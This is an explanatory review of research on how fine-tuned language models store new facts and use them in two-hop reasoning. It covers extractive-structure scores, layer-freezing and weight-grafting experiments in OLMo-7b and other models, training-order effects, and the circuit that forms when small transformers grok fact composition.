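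Balesni and colleagues propose that the bridge entity has to play two roles that training never connects. Learning that Russ is married to Hay produces an activation that makes the model output "Hay". Learning that Hay was born in Showing teaches the model to respond to "Hay" as an input. To answer where Russ's spouse was born, the activation that would produce the name "Hay" has to trigger the second lookup directly, and it may have the wrong form to do so. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found a similar mismatch in small transformers trained from scratch, where training on single facts mainly taught the upper layers to output a retrieved entity rather than look up another fact about it.

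This could also explain why an old second fact helps. Pretraining texts mention a real programming language such as Scala in many contexts, and some describe it without naming it. The model may therefore have learned to retrieve Scala's creator from an internal representation of the language as well as from its name. The few training templates about an invented person like Hay would be much less likely to teach this. This explanation remains a conjecture. Balesni and colleagues tested only a new first fact with an old second one. Feng and colleagues also tested the reverse order, and used measures called extractive scores to find the layers involved.

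Already knowing the second fact only partly solves the problem. When Shi repeated the experiment with Llama 3 8B, ordinary fine-tuning gave 17% accuracy, compared with 67% when the question named the real entity. Shi then trained the model so that its activation for a description of the entity matched its activation for the entity's name, and accuracy rose to 49%. The second lookup was the same in both cases, so much of the failure after ordinary fine-tuning came from how the model represented the new first fact as input to that lookup.

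## Extractive structures: the parts that store, query and process a new fact

Shi's result suggests that a new fact supports a second lookup only if the network represents it in a form that later layers can use. Feng and colleagues (ICML 2025) study the same problem through the weights, comparing a model before and after fine-tuning and sorting its extractive structures by what each component contributes to an implication.

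A component here means one attention head or one MLP at one layer and one token position. The layer 10 MLP at "Doe" is therefore a different component from the layer 10 MLP at "speak", even though both use the same weights.

### Three roles

Informative components store the new fact as a change in their weights. Fine-tuning changes every part of the network a little, but only the changes in these components matter for the fact's implications. Upstream components turn the prompt into an input that makes the informative components produce the fact. Downstream components turn the fact into the answer. Both can do so with the weights they had before fine-tuning.

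When a model fine-tuned on "John Doe lives in Tokyo" receives the prompt "The people in the city John Doe is from speak", upstream components build a vector representing John Doe at the tokens of his name. Fine-tuning has changed the informative components, mostly MLPs at the same tokens, so that they now respond to this vector by adding information about Tokyo to the residual stream. Attention carries that information to the last token, "speak", where downstream MLPs use what the model learned about Tokyo in pretraining to raise the probability of "Japanese".

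A component's role depends on the fact and the question. A component that looks up the language spoken in Tokyo is downstream when the new fact is where John Doe lives, but it would be informative if the new fact were that people in Tokyo speak a different language. Feng and colleagues argue that upstream and downstream components form during pretraining, when the model is trained on implications of facts it has already learned.

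### A score for each role

Feng and colleagues define one score for each of the three roles. All the scores use a reward *R*, the log-probability that the model gives to the first token of the correct answer to the implication, here "Japanese". For a given component of the pretrained model, let *z* be the input, *w* the weights and *y* = *f*(*z*, *w*) the output. A prime marks the same quantity in the fine-tuned model. *R*[*a* ← *b*] is the reward after replacing *a* with *b* in the pretrained model and letting the effects carry through to the model's output.

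The informative score is

*I* = *R*[*w* ← *w*′] − *R*

This is the gain from installing one component's fine-tuned weights in an otherwise unchanged model. If "Japanese" becomes more probable, that component's weight change contains useful information about John Doe. Nief and colleagues swap weights in a similar way, but they usually swap many components at once and test recall of the fact itself.

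The downstream score is

*D* = *R*[*y* ← *f*(*z*′, *w*)] − *R*

Here the component keeps its old weights but receives the input it would get in the fine-tuned model. If the earlier layers have learned where John Doe lives, this input may contain Tokyo. A component that can already map Tokyo to "Japanese" will then raise the reward. Keeping the old weights rules out gains from anything the component itself learned in fine-tuning.

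Upstream components are harder to find, since neither their weights nor their inputs need to change. What changes is how much the later layers depend on their output. Feng and colleagues therefore first define the importance *M* of a component as the reward that the model loses when they replace the component's output with its average over the dataset, ȳ:

*M* = *R* − *R*[*y* ← ȳ]

The average keeps what all the prompts have in common and removes what is specific to John Doe. The upstream score is the rise in importance when all the later layers, whose weights are *V*, receive their fine-tuned values:

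*U* = *M*[*V* ← *V*′] − *M*

In the pretrained model, replacing the vector for John Doe with that of an average person should have little effect on the probability of "Japanese", because the model contains no information about where he lives. Once the later layers associate him with Tokyo, the same replacement lowers that probability.

A miniature network shows how the scores separate the roles. Suppose it has three components in a row and the reward is the product *d* · *w* · *u*. The first component outputs *u* = 1 for John Doe, with a baseline of 0. The second multiplies this by a weight *w*, which fine-tuning raises from 0 to 1. The third multiplies the result by *d* = 2, which stays the same. The reward is 0 before fine-tuning and 2 afterwards, and each component scores on exactly one measure:

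| Component | Informative | Downstream | Upstream |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: recognizes John Doe | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Second: gets from John Doe to Tokyo | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Third: gets from Tokyo to "Japanese" | 0 | 2 | 0 |

These roles are less clearly separated in a real model, because fine-tuning changes all the components and one component can both store part of a fact and pass on another part.

### Estimating the scores

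Computing these scores exactly would take a separate run for every component. A prompt of ten tokens in a model with 32 layers already has 320 MLP components, and far more attention heads. Feng and colleagues use a first-order approximation instead. For any quantity *v* in the network,

*R*[*v* ← *v*₁] − *R*[*v* ← *v*₂] ≈ (∂*R*/∂*v*) · (*v*₁ − *v*₂)

Multiplying the gradient ∂*R*/∂*v* by the size of the change gives an estimate of the effect. One backward pass, the computation that training uses to obtain gradients, supplies the gradient for every component at once. The first two scores become

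*I* ≈ (∂*R*/∂*w*) · (*w*′ − *w*)

*D* ≈ (∂*R*/∂*y*) · (*f*(*z*′, *w*) − *y*)

Computing the informative scores of all components then takes one forward and one backward pass. Computing the downstream scores takes about three forward passes and one backward pass, because the old components also have to process the new inputs.

The same approximation doesn't make the upstream score cheap. It gives

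*U* ≈ (∂*R*/∂*y*[*V* ← *V*′] − ∂*R*/∂*y*) · (*y* − ȳ)

The first gradient is computed on a hybrid model in which only the layers after the component have their fine-tuned weights. Components in different layers need different hybrids, so the number of passes grows with the model's depth. Feng and colleagues instead use the gradient from the fully fine-tuned model, which takes a single forward and backward pass for all components.

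This surrogate measures something slightly different because, in the fully fine-tuned model, the earlier layers and the component itself have also changed, and they can affect how the later layers respond to *y*. An upstream score may therefore include the effect of these changes even if the later weights contribute nothing.

The surrogate does have a justification of its own. Write *q* for ∂*R*/∂*y*. To first order, the importance of a component is *q* · (*y* − ȳ), and if the baseline stays fixed, fine-tuning changes it by

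Δ*M* ≈ Δ*q* · (*y* − ȳ) + *q* · (change in *y* due to new weights) + *q* · (change in *y* due to new input)

The first term is the surrogate upstream score, the second is the informative score, and the third is the downstream score. Because all three are parts of a single quantity, it is reasonable to compare their sizes.

The approximation behind these scores works best when the weight changes are small. An MLP neuron that does not respond to John Doe before fine-tuning may have a gradient of zero. If fine-tuning makes the neuron respond strongly, the approximation can miss it. The changes in these experiments are probably small, since the learning rate was low and the model saw each fact only eight times. Even so, the scores are better at suggesting where a fact is stored than at proving it, and Feng and colleagues tested them by holding layers fixed.

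### One fact in two positions

Both datasets use the same 20 invented people and 20 real cities. Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the lists. The people have ordinary names such as Grace Miller and Ethan Parker, and each has a randomly assigned city.

In the FIRST-HOP dataset, the training text is "[Name] lives in [city]", and the test prompt is "The people in the city [Name] is from speak". The new fact comes first in the chain and the old fact second:

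John Doe → (new) Tokyo → (known) Japanese

In the SECOND-HOP dataset, the training text is "The mayor of [city] is [Name]", and the test prompt is "The mayor of the city that contains [landmark] is". Now the old fact comes first:

Tower Bridge → (known) London → (new) John Doe

Each dataset has one wording for the facts and one for the implications. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-7b for eight passes through the 20 facts, computing the loss only on the answers. They started from a checkpoint saved just before the last phase of pretraining, in which the developers lower the learning rate to zero.

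The mean rank is the correct answer's average position among the 20 possible answers in each dataset, so random guessing gives 9.5. Fine-tuning lowered it from 9.50 to 1.80 on SECOND-HOP implications, compared with a final value of 0.00 on FIRST-HOP. The model could therefore use a new fact in either position, though somewhat less reliably in the second.

### Where the scores are high

In OLMo-7b, the scores are high in much the same two places for both datasets, but the roles of those places change with the position of the new fact:

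| Location | FIRST-HOP | SECOND-HOP |
|---|---|---|
| Early and middle MLPs at the head entity | Informative: John Doe → Tokyo | Upstream: Tower Bridge → London |
| Late MLPs at the last token | Downstream: Tokyo → Japanese | Informative: London → John Doe |

A figure caption in the study places the second lookup in the early-middle MLPs, but the study's text and layer-freezing results place it in the late MLPs.

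This matches the sequence that Biran and colleagues, among others, found for facts from pretraining. It adds that fine-tuning can insert a new fact into either step while the model still uses its old knowledge for the other.

On FIRST-HOP, the informative scores were high at both tokens of a name, "John" as well as "Doe", while earlier work had emphasized the last token of the subject. The dataset may have encouraged this, because each of its 20 people has a different first name. The first name alone identifies the person, so the model can learn to associate "Grace" with a city before it reaches "Miller".

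The late attention heads at the last token also had high informative scores on both datasets. Attention heads can therefore store facts as well as move them, which is consistent with the role of the attention output matrices in Nief and colleagues' film experiments.

### Freezing layers during training

If the scores are right, a model that can store new facts only in its late layers should fail on FIRST-HOP implications but succeed on SECOND-HOP ones. A model that can use only its early and middle layers should do the reverse. Feng and colleagues tested this by keeping either the first 24 or the last 8 of OLMo-7b's 32 layers at their pretrained values during fine-tuning. In a second version, they fine-tuned all the layers and then reset one of the two groups to its pretrained values. The mean ranks were:

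| Layers with pretrained weights | FIRST-HOP facts | FIRST-HOP implications | SECOND-HOP facts | SECOND-HOP implications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.80 |
| First 24, frozen during training | 0.00 | 6.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Last 8, frozen during training | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 6.60 |
| First 24, reset afterwards | 5.10 | 8.40 | 0.95 | 1.85 |
| Last 8, reset afterwards | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 6.30 |
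| All (no fine-tuning) | 9.20 | 9.25 | 9.10 | 9.50 |

As predicted, the model recalled every fact perfectly whichever group was frozen, but it could use the facts for only one kind of question.

The failure on FIRST-HOP fits the earlier explanation that late layers retrieve "Tokyo" too late for the model to look up the language.

On SECOND-HOP, the late layers are the useful ones. The frozen lower layers can still link Tower Bridge to London, and the last eight layers then supply the new mayor. Performance on implications improved from 1.80 to 0.50, perhaps because the model had to store each fact where it is needed for this question. This result also qualifies a hypothesis by Dai and colleagues, who suspect that fine-tuning often stores facts in early or very late layers, away from the middle layers used in multi-step reasoning. Late storage did not prevent such reasoning in the mayor experiment,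 because the new fact was needed only in the last step.

It is less obvious why the model fails on SECOND-HOP when the last eight layers are frozen. The prompt "The mayor of London is" names London, so the lower layers can add the new mayor's name to the vector at that token. The landmark question doesn't name London, so the model has to infer it internally. Part of the problem may be that it does this too late, but the other 24 layers should leave some room for a second lookup, since Biran and colleagues found that bridge entities such as London often appear in the first half of a network. The lower layers may instead have learned to respond to the word "London" at its own position, and this response may not carry over when the model infers London at another position.

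During training, it is not known which hop of a later inference a fact will supply, so Feng and colleagues expect ordinary fine-tuning to spread facts across all the layers. They suggest that knowledge editing should do the same.

### Resetting layers afterwards

Freezing some layers during fine-tuning shows where a model can store a fact, since the other layers can compensate as they train. Resetting layers after ordinary fine-tuning allows no compensation, so it shows how much the model relies on the changes that training made in those layers.

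The difference is clearest for FIRST-HOP facts. The last eight layers could learn these facts perfectly when no other layers could. But after ordinary fine-tuning, resetting the first 24 layers raised the facts' mean rank to 5.10, so the last eight had stored only part of what the model needed. Resetting the last eight made no difference to either facts or implications, so ordinary fine-tuning evidently put enough information about these facts in the early and middle layers to support both.

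The facts about mayors were more evenly spread. The model could still recall them fairly well after a reset of the first 24 layers (0.95) and almost perfectly after a reset of the last eight (0.10). So it held the facts in both places, but it depended on the late copy for their implications. The mean rank of the implications barely moved when the early changes were removed, from 1.80 to 1.85, but rose to 6.30 when the late ones were.

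Feng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning stores facts across all layers but disproportionately in the early and middle ones. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because one group has three times as many layers as the other. Resetting layers can also do more than delete a fact, because the remaining layers learned alongside them and may no longer work properly after the reset. Since both versions of the experiment use the same boundary, they cannot show whether the layers' roles change abruptly near layer 24 or gradually over many layers.

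### How much the results can support

Each mean rank in the table covers only 20 questions. One answer that drops from first place to last raises the mean by 0.95, so the improvement from 1.80 to 0.50 could come from two or three questions. All the values are multiples of 0.05, as a single run over 20 questions would produce. A few unlucky questions could much less easily explain the large effects, such as the rise from 0.00 to 6.50.

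Ranking names in a fixed list is also easier than producing an answer. The model probably knows of London's real mayor, but that name is not among the options. If the model gave the real mayor the highest probability and the invented one the second highest, the mean rank could still be 0.00. For the facts, the test prompt is the exact training sentence, so a perfect score shows only that the model has memorized that sentence.

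A model can also answer the FIRST-HOP questions with only a rough idea of the bridge entity. The 20 cities are all in different countries and are paired with different languages. Fine-tuning might give John Doe's name a general association with Japan, which would be enough to rank "Japanese" above the other 19 languages. A question whose answer differs between Tokyo and Osaka would better test whether the model retrieves the city.

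Balesni and colleagues consider the design well controlled but urge caution because it covers a single type of entity. They ran their own test of new first-hop facts, with 17 sets of about 20 facts each and 63 kinds of question. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts but answered about 20% of the two-hop questions correctly. This suggests that the near-perfect ranks on FIRST-HOP are not a good guide to how often a model can use such facts.

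Storing two new facts in the right order did not make a model combine them, but this result is weaker evidence against the framework than it might appear. The experiment confined the second fact to layers 12–24 of Llama 3 8B. In OLMo-7b, which also has 32 layers, a new second-hop fact was most useful in the last eight, and the Llama experiment kept the second fact out of nearly all of the corresponding layers. Repeating the experiment with the second fact in the last eight layers would be a fairer test.

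The SECOND-HOP result differs from what Zhang and colleagues found in small transformers, whose upper layers did not learn to look up facts from training on single facts. In OLMo-7b, training on single facts about mayors put a usable copy of those facts in the late layers. Pretraining may have already built late components that look up facts about an internally retrieved city, so fine-tuning could add the new facts to them. Neither study tests this explanation.

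There is better evidence for a central assumption of the framework, that the downstream components still work after fine-tuning. Shi fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on changed facts, such as a person's new citizenship, and asked two-hop questions that depended on them. The model answered 21% to 28% correctly, depending on the fine-tuning method. Shi then replaced the activation at the end of the phrase describing the bridge entity with the original model's activation for the correct entity. Accuracy rose to 54–55%, slightly above the unedited model's 51% on the same chains with its original facts. Inserting the activation for the old entity or an unrelated one gave at most 20%. The components for the second lookup evidently still worked when given a suitable input.

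Generalization also depends strongly on the learning rate. Feng and colleagues tried four rates from 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁵, with 4 to 16 passes through the data and five random seeds. At both 3 × 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵, OLMo-7b appeared to learn the facts fully, but ranked the implications much worse at the higher rate. Training loss or recall alone would not reveal this difference. A higher rate might store the facts in different layers, or in the same layers in a form that the downstream components can't use. Applying the extractive scores to both models might help distinguish these possibilities.

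Like OLMo-7b, Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2 7B generalized on FIRST-HOP at some learning rates, though the rates that worked differed between models. They did worse on SECOND-HOP, but the mean rank still fell clearly with every random seed. The effects were weaker in these models than in OLMo-7b and more sensitive to the training settings, and Feng and colleagues do not know why. Their experiments on the three models covered behaviour, the order of training data and weight grafting, but not the extractive scores or layer freezing, so the evidence for where each role is located comes only from OLMo-7b.

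## Why the order of facts and implications matters in training

After OLMo-7b learned where John Doe lives, its downstream components could use the new fact to produce the implied answer, "Japanese", with their original weights. Pretraining must somehow have matched these components to the way gradient descent stores facts. Feng and colleagues suggest that this match develops when a model is trained on an implication of a fact it already knows. If so, a model should learn to use a type of fact only when the facts come before their implications in training.

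### How a model could learn to use its own stored facts

Suppose a model has learned in pretraining that a violinist lives in Madrid. A later document says that people in the violinist's city speak Spanish, without naming the city. Training on this document can make "Spanish" more probable either by memorizing a direct association between the violinist and Spanish or by strengthening a path that retrieves Madrid from the weights and then goes from Madrid to Spanish. That path also works for anyone else the model has stored in the same way as living in Madrid. If the document about the language comes first, the weights contain no city for the violinist, so training can lower the loss only by memorizing the direct association.

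A simple calculation shows how this could happen. Let the score for "Spanish" be

*s* = *w*·*d* + *m*

Here *w* is the strength of the stored link from the violinist to Madrid, *d* is the link from an internally retrieved Madrid to Spanish, and *m* is the direct link from the violinist to Spanish. The gradients are

∂*s*/∂*d* = *w* and ∂*s*/∂*m* = 1

When *w* = 0, training on the implication changes only *m*. When *w* = 1, each sentence changes *d* and one resident's *m* by the same amount. All residents of Madrid share *d*, but each has a separate *m*. If the training data cover four residents and both kinds of link start at zero, *d* therefore grows four times as fast as each *m* and supplies four fifths of the score. A fifth resident, whom the model learns about later, gets that part of the score without any training on the implication about them. Real networks don't separate these links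 so neatly, but the example suggests that even the favourable order should leave some memorization.

The order would not matter if training always found the weights that best fit the data. Reordering the same texts doesn't change the average loss of any given set of weights, as *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) points out. It changes only which weights training passes through. On this hypothesis, what a model learns from an implication depends on what it already knows at that point.

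### Three orders of the same data

Feng and colleagues needed implications that the model could not have learned in pretraining, so they assigned a random animal to each of 20 cities. The "dax" relation links a person to a city, and the "wug" relation links a person to that city's animal. No training sentence pairs Tokyo with its animal, the tiger, so the model can learn the pairing only by connecting two separate sentences about the same person.

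The researchers trained three copies of OLMo-7b on both kinds of sentence for 80 people. Each copy was trained on all 160 sentences eight times, but in a different order. The first copy completed all eight passes through the facts before starting the implications, and the second did the reverse. For the third, the researchers shuffled the facts and implications together and reshuffled them after each pass. They then fine-tuned each copy on "dax" facts about 20 new people, using the same cities, and tested whether it could rank these people's animals correctly.

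All three copies learned their training sentences. The facts-first and mixed copies generalized well to the new people, but the implications-first copy did much worse. The mixed order probably works because the sentences repeat. After the first pass, the model has seen every fact, so whenever it sees an implication again, it has already seen the matching fact.

Forgetting might explain part of the difference. The implications-first copy ended its training on facts and was then fine-tuned on more facts, so it had gone longest without training on any animals. But the test ranks only the 20 animals against each other, so the model doesn't have to remember that an animal should follow "wug". The weight-grafting experiment also supports the proposed mechanism without comparing the three orders.

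The result shows something narrower than a general ability to combine facts, because the model had already been trained on implications involving each of the new people's cities. OLMo-7b had also completed nearly all of its pretraining before the experiment, so it probably needed to learn only the last step, from a city to an animal.

### Moving the learned step into another model

When the facts come first, the model should learn this last step in the second half of training, when it learns the implications. Feng and colleagues tested this with weight grafting, which adds the weight change from that half to another copy of the model. They trained the other copy on counterfactual facts, in which the same 80 people were randomly assigned new cities. For example, John Doe might be paired with Paris instead of Tokyo, while Tokyo's animal was still the tiger.

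As a control, they grafted the weight change from a model that had learned the implications without the facts. With *W* for the pretrained weights, *I* for the implications and *F*′ for the counterfactual facts, the control is

*W*(control) = *W*(*F*′) + [*W*(*I*) − *W*]

According to the hypothesis, a model that has not learned the facts can only memorize their implications. If weight changes simply added up, one could write *R* for the step from cities to animals and *M* for the memorized pairs of people and animals:

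*W*(graft) ≈ *W*(*F*′) + *R* + *M*

*W*(control) ≈ *W*(*F*′) + *M*

The two parts favour different answers to "John Doe wug the". *R* favours the animal of Paris, John Doe's new city, and *M* favours the tiger. The mean ranks below are for 20 options, where guessing gives 9.5:

| Weights | Counterfactual implications | Original implications | Counterfactual facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual facts only | 9.13 | 8.55 | 0.00 |
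| Graft | 1.13 | 3.30 | 0.10 |
| Control | 8.38 | 0.43 | 0.32 |

The graft lowered the mean rank of the counterfactual implications from 9.13 to 1.13, while the control barely improved it. The weight change must therefore contain a step from cities to animals that also works when people have different cities. This is the best evidence for the hypothesis, since memorized pairs of people and animals could not produce it.

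The graft also transferred some of the original implications, with a mean rank of 3.30. The original animals should rank close to chance if the graft contained only the step from cities to animals, so the model had also memorized some of the pairs. When Feng and colleagues repeated the experiment with five random seeds, the original cities had a mean rank of 8.4 after the graft, close to chance, so the model was probably not working out the original animals from transferred facts.

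The counterfactual implications had a mean rank of 1.7 on average across these repeated runs, so the reported 1.13 is somewhat better than typical. Even with the same data in the same order, the balance between memorization and learning the reusable step depended on the learning rate. At a third of the main rate, the mean rank was 5.2 for the counterfactual implications and 1.3 for the original ones, so the transferred weights contained more memorization and less of the reusable step. At about three times the main rate, the values were 3.6 and 2.3.

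Other models memorized more. The table gives each model's best result on counterfactual implications among the learning rates and numbers of passes that Feng and colleagues tried, averaged over five seeds:

| Model | Counterfactual implications, graft | Original implications, graft | Counterfactual implications, control |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-7b | 1.5 | 3.6 | 8.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | 3.7 | 2.5 | 9.4 |
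| Qwen 2 7B | 4.6 | 2.9 | 9.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.2 | 1.7 | 9.3 |

The graft clearly beat the control in every model, but the counterfactual animals ranked above the original ones only in OLMo-7b. These figures are also somewhat inflated, because they come from settings chosen after seeing the results.

Feng and colleagues then tried to locate the transferred step in OLMo-7b. They used informative scores to find the components whose grafted weights helped with counterfactual implications. Separately, they fine-tuned the grafted model on facts about new people and used downstream scores to find the components that processed those facts. If the graft had installed downstream components, the two sets of scores should agree, but they correlated only weakly, with an *r*² of 0.10 for MLPs and 0.07 for attention heads. The graft evidently works, but these scores are poor evidence of where in the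 network it works.

### Generalization that the hypothesis does not predict

In the simple calculation above, *d* stays at zero when all the implications come first, so the model should not generalize. In OLMo-7b, however, the implications-first copy generalized a little. In the other three models, facts-first training did better than implications-first training under some settings and about equally well under others, sometimes with clearly useful generalization from both orders. Feng and colleagues conclude that another, unknown mechanism must also contribute.

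The model may come to represent people from the same city in similar ways. After implications-first training, the internal vectors for several people already lead to "tiger". When the model then learns that these people are all from Tokyo, it may link Tokyo to what their vectors share. Teaching it that a new person is from Tokyo could then make that person's vector more like theirs, which would raise the probability of "tiger" without a separate step from city to animal. Feng and colleagues did not test this, but comparing the vectors before and after fine-tuning would be a first step.

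### Exposure matters as well as order

Favourable order doesn't guarantee that a model will learn to combine new facts. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained small GPT-2 models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people. Each person had a friend, an enemy, and attributes such as a birthday. For some of these people, the training data also contained two-hop statements, such as the birthday of someone's friend. The researchers mixed these statements with the biographies throughout pretraining, then fine-tuned the models on questions about some of the people in them.

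The model answered 54% of two-hop questions correctly when the two-hop statements left out the friend's name, but only 2% when they included it. These questions were about people who had appeared in such statements in pretraining but not in the fine-tuning questions. This gap would be expected if models learn to use stored facts only when they have to retrieve them. When a sentence names the friend, the model can use that name to look up the birthday, so training on the sentence does little to teach it to retrieve the friend's name internally.

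The best mixture of formats reached 76%. For people who had never appeared in a two-hop statement, accuracy stayed at 1% to 2% in every condition, even though the model trained on this mixture recalled 82% of their individual facts. In the "dax" experiment, the model trained on the mixed order did generalize to new people, but those people shared 20 cities with the people in the training implications. In the biographies, the friends of the held-out people were also held out, so training never required the model to retrieve a fact about any of them from an internal representation. Karmim and colleagues conclude that their models learned associations specific to the people they had seen rather than a reusable way of combining facts. They didn't vary the order of the data, so their results don't test the ordering effect.

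In another experiment, training on questions before the articles that answer them worked better than the reverse, although this order looks less favourable. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*, trained Llama 2 7B on Wikipedia articles about films and on questions about those articles. They then trained it on articles about other films and tested it on questions about these. Accuracy was 38.2% when all repetitions of a question came before its article. It was 27.2% when they came after, about the same as with no earlier training on the film articles (27.6%). When repetitions of questions and articles alternated, so that most came both before and after each other, the gap was smaller, with accuracy of 45.9% for questions first and 43.2% for articles first.

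These questions ask for facts stated in the articles, and a question with its answer is just a simple statement of the fact, so they are not implications in the sense used by Feng and colleagues. Jiang and colleagues suspect that learning the questions first leads the model to store the content of later articles in a form it can retrieve when questioned. In terms of the communication problem, training on questions first may improve how the model encodes new facts, while training on facts first improves how it decodes them. Jiang and colleagues measured only accuracy, so the comparison with extractive structures is speculative.

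### Traces of training order in activations

Models also retain some information about when they learned something. Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025), in *Fresh in memory*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on six datasets in turn. Each dataset contained questions and answers about different historical figures, whose names the researchers had replaced with invented aliases. Afterwards they gave the model a new type of question about the aliases and averaged its activations for each dataset. Call these averages *c*₁ to *c*₆. They then computed a direction *v* by averaging *c*₁ − *c*₆ over several runs and prompts, and projected each average onto it:

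position of dataset *k* = *v*·*c*ₖ

The six positions matched the order of training exactly. A linear probe could tell aliases in the first dataset from those in the last with over 90% accuracy, even for aliases it had not been trained on. The direction seems mainly to track how recently the model was trained on the data. When the researchers trained the model again on one of the earlier datasets, that dataset's average moved to the most recent end.

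Recency is only part of the explanation, because a trace of the training order survived when all the datasets were equally recent. After 30 more passes through all six datasets mixed together, the probe's accuracy was still about 63%, compared with 50% by chance. Krasheninnikov and colleagues suggest that gradient descent does little to remove a distinction that doesn't raise the loss. Memorized implications might persist for a similar reason once they fit the training data, but nobody has tested whether further mixed training would repair the implications-first copy in the "dax" experiment.

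The researchers ruled out several simpler explanations, such as differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence. They also fine-tuned a model to report which of two training stages an alias came from, with 79.8% accuracy on new aliases. But they did not show that models use this information when answering ordinary questions. The trace is evidence that training order has a lasting effect on a network, but not that this effect causes the failure to use facts that appear in training after their implications.

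### Evidence from pretraining

The "dax" experiment trained each copy of the model for only 160 steps, with eight sentences per step, starting from a checkpoint taken after 477,000 steps of pretraining. As of October 2026, no independent replication seems to have been published, and no published experiment appears to have controlled the order of facts and implications throughout a full pretraining run.

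The closest evidence at larger scale comes from an observational study, which didn't vary the order of the training data. In *What do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) followed nine open models with 410 million to 13 billion parameters through up to a trillion tokens of pretraining. They tested the models on 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them, such as putting a verb into its "-ing" form and then into capitals. Models mostly mastered a combination after its parts, and different models acquired the skills in a similar order. This fits the idea that models build on what they already know, but the combinations may have come later simply because they are harder.

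Experiments that change the order of pretraining data have used small models and measured other things. In *Specialists Learn Faster*, a 110-million-parameter model took 53 steps to overwrite a stored fact after chronological pretraining and 89 after shuffled pretraining. *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that showing texts with more varied verbs early improved accuracy on one grammatical test by about 9 percentage points on average across models with 14 to 410 million parameters, but not in the largest of them. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (Yao, Du and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the question of combining facts. It found that a curriculum, a planned order of training examples, reduced the data small models needed to learn multi-hop reasoning without written steps, although they still needed a lot.

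The size of the effect in ordinary pretraining is unclear. Well-known facts appear many times in a shuffled dataset, so most of their implications will come after at least one mention of the fact, much as in the mixed order. Order should matter more for rare facts, which may appear only once or twice, and in fine-tuning, where developers choose the order of the data.

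## The circuit for composing two facts after grokking

Researchers rarely know everything in a pretrained model's training data, so it is hard to say what data the model needed before it could combine two stored facts. Some therefore train small transformers from scratch on artificial facts, so they can control every fact and inference in the training data. Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) used this method in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners* and found that a standard transformer can learn to compose facts without writing out intermediate steps, but only if training continues long after the model has fitted its training data. Power and colleagues had earlier described this kind of late generalization, called grokking, on small algorithmic tasks.

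### An artificial world of 40,000 facts

Wang and colleagues generated 2,000 entities and 200 relations, each a single token with no meaning. They gave every entity 20 random relations, each leading to a random entity, for a total of 40,000 atomic facts. With familiar names, two such facts might be "Imagine, performer, Lennon" and "Lennon, spouse, Ono". Together they give the inferred fact "Imagine, performer, spouse, Ono". The model had to predict the last token from the first three, so the bridge entity, Lennon, never appeared in a two-hop query.

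The researchers kept 5% of the atomic facts, the 2,000 out-of-distribution facts, out of all trained compositions, so the model saw them only on their own. The other 38,000, the in-distribution facts, also appeared as parts of inferred facts. In the main run, the training set contained 7.2 inferred facts for each in-distribution fact, or 273,600 in total. About 19 in-distribution facts can follow each in-distribution fact, so the training set covered a little under 40% of the possible combinations.

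The model was an eight-layer version of GPT-2. After about 14,000 training steps, it answered over 99% of the training queries correctly, but its accuracy on unseen combinations of in-distribution facts had not exceeded 9.2%. This accuracy kept rising and was almost perfect after roughly 700,000 steps, about 50 times as many. Even after two million steps, the model scored zero on combinations of two out-of-distribution facts.

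The pattern held in other versions of the experiment. Larger models needed fewer training steps but showed the same successes and failures. When Wang and colleagues gave entities two-token names that shared some tokens, the model still generalized, but later.

### Two lookups in one forward pass

A two-hop query has three tokens: the head entity, the first relation and the second relation. The model reads its answer off the vector at the third token after layer 8. After grokking, the computation has three parts:

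1. In the lower layers, the model retrieves the first fact at the position of the first relation. By layer 5, the vector at "performer" represents Lennon.
2. Meanwhile, the model holds back the second relation. At layer 5, the vector at "spouse" still represents "spouse".
3. In the layers from 5 to 8, the model combines these two vectors, retrieves the second fact and produces "Ono" at the last position.

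This is the generalizing circuit, and it has the same order as the serial recall that Biran and colleagues found in pretrained models.

Wang and colleagues identified the circuit with the logit lens and causal tracing, a form of activation patching. For each state of interest, they replaced the token at its position with another of the same type, such as one relation with another, so that the final answer changed. They then copied the state's activation from the altered query into a run on the normal one. The state's causal strength is the share of queries in which the copied activation changed the model's top prediction.

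They measured these strengths on 300 inferred facts from the training set, in a model trained on 9.0 inferred facts per atomic fact. By layer 5, the head entity's position had little influence on the answer. Changing the head entity or the first relation also did not affect the layer 5 vector at the second relation. This left two vectors at layer 5 between the input and the answer, one for the bridge and one for the second relation.

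The researchers then repeated the measurements on checkpoints from different stages of training. When the model had just fitted its training data, the layer 5 vector at the first relation had very little effect on the answer, but this effect grew greatly during grokking. The second relation also became easier to read from the layer 5 vector at its own position.

The bridge entity, by contrast, was readable from the start, and training on atomic facts was enough to make it so. The model had to complete "Imagine, performer" with "Lennon", and since attention cannot use later tokens, the vector at "performer" is the same whether or not "spouse" follows. Grokking added a second lookup that used this vector. Before that, the model had probably memorized a direct association between the whole query and its answer. A replication by Zhang and colleagues supports this, because early in training the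 logit lens showed the answer to a two-hop query before the model had clearly formed the bridge.

All 300 traced queries came from the training data, so the tracing does not directly show how the model answers new ones. But its near-perfect accuracy on unseen combinations would be hard to explain without a similar circuit. Causal tracing also shows only that a vector affects the answer, and a different test is needed to show that the vector represents Lennon.

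### Why the model stops memorizing

When grokking begins, the model already answers the training queries correctly, so improving its predictions on them cannot be the main cause of the change. Wang and colleagues attribute the change to circuit efficiency, an idea that Varma and colleagues proposed for other cases of grokking. A memorizing circuit and a generalizing circuit can both fit the data, but the generalizing one stores fewer facts.

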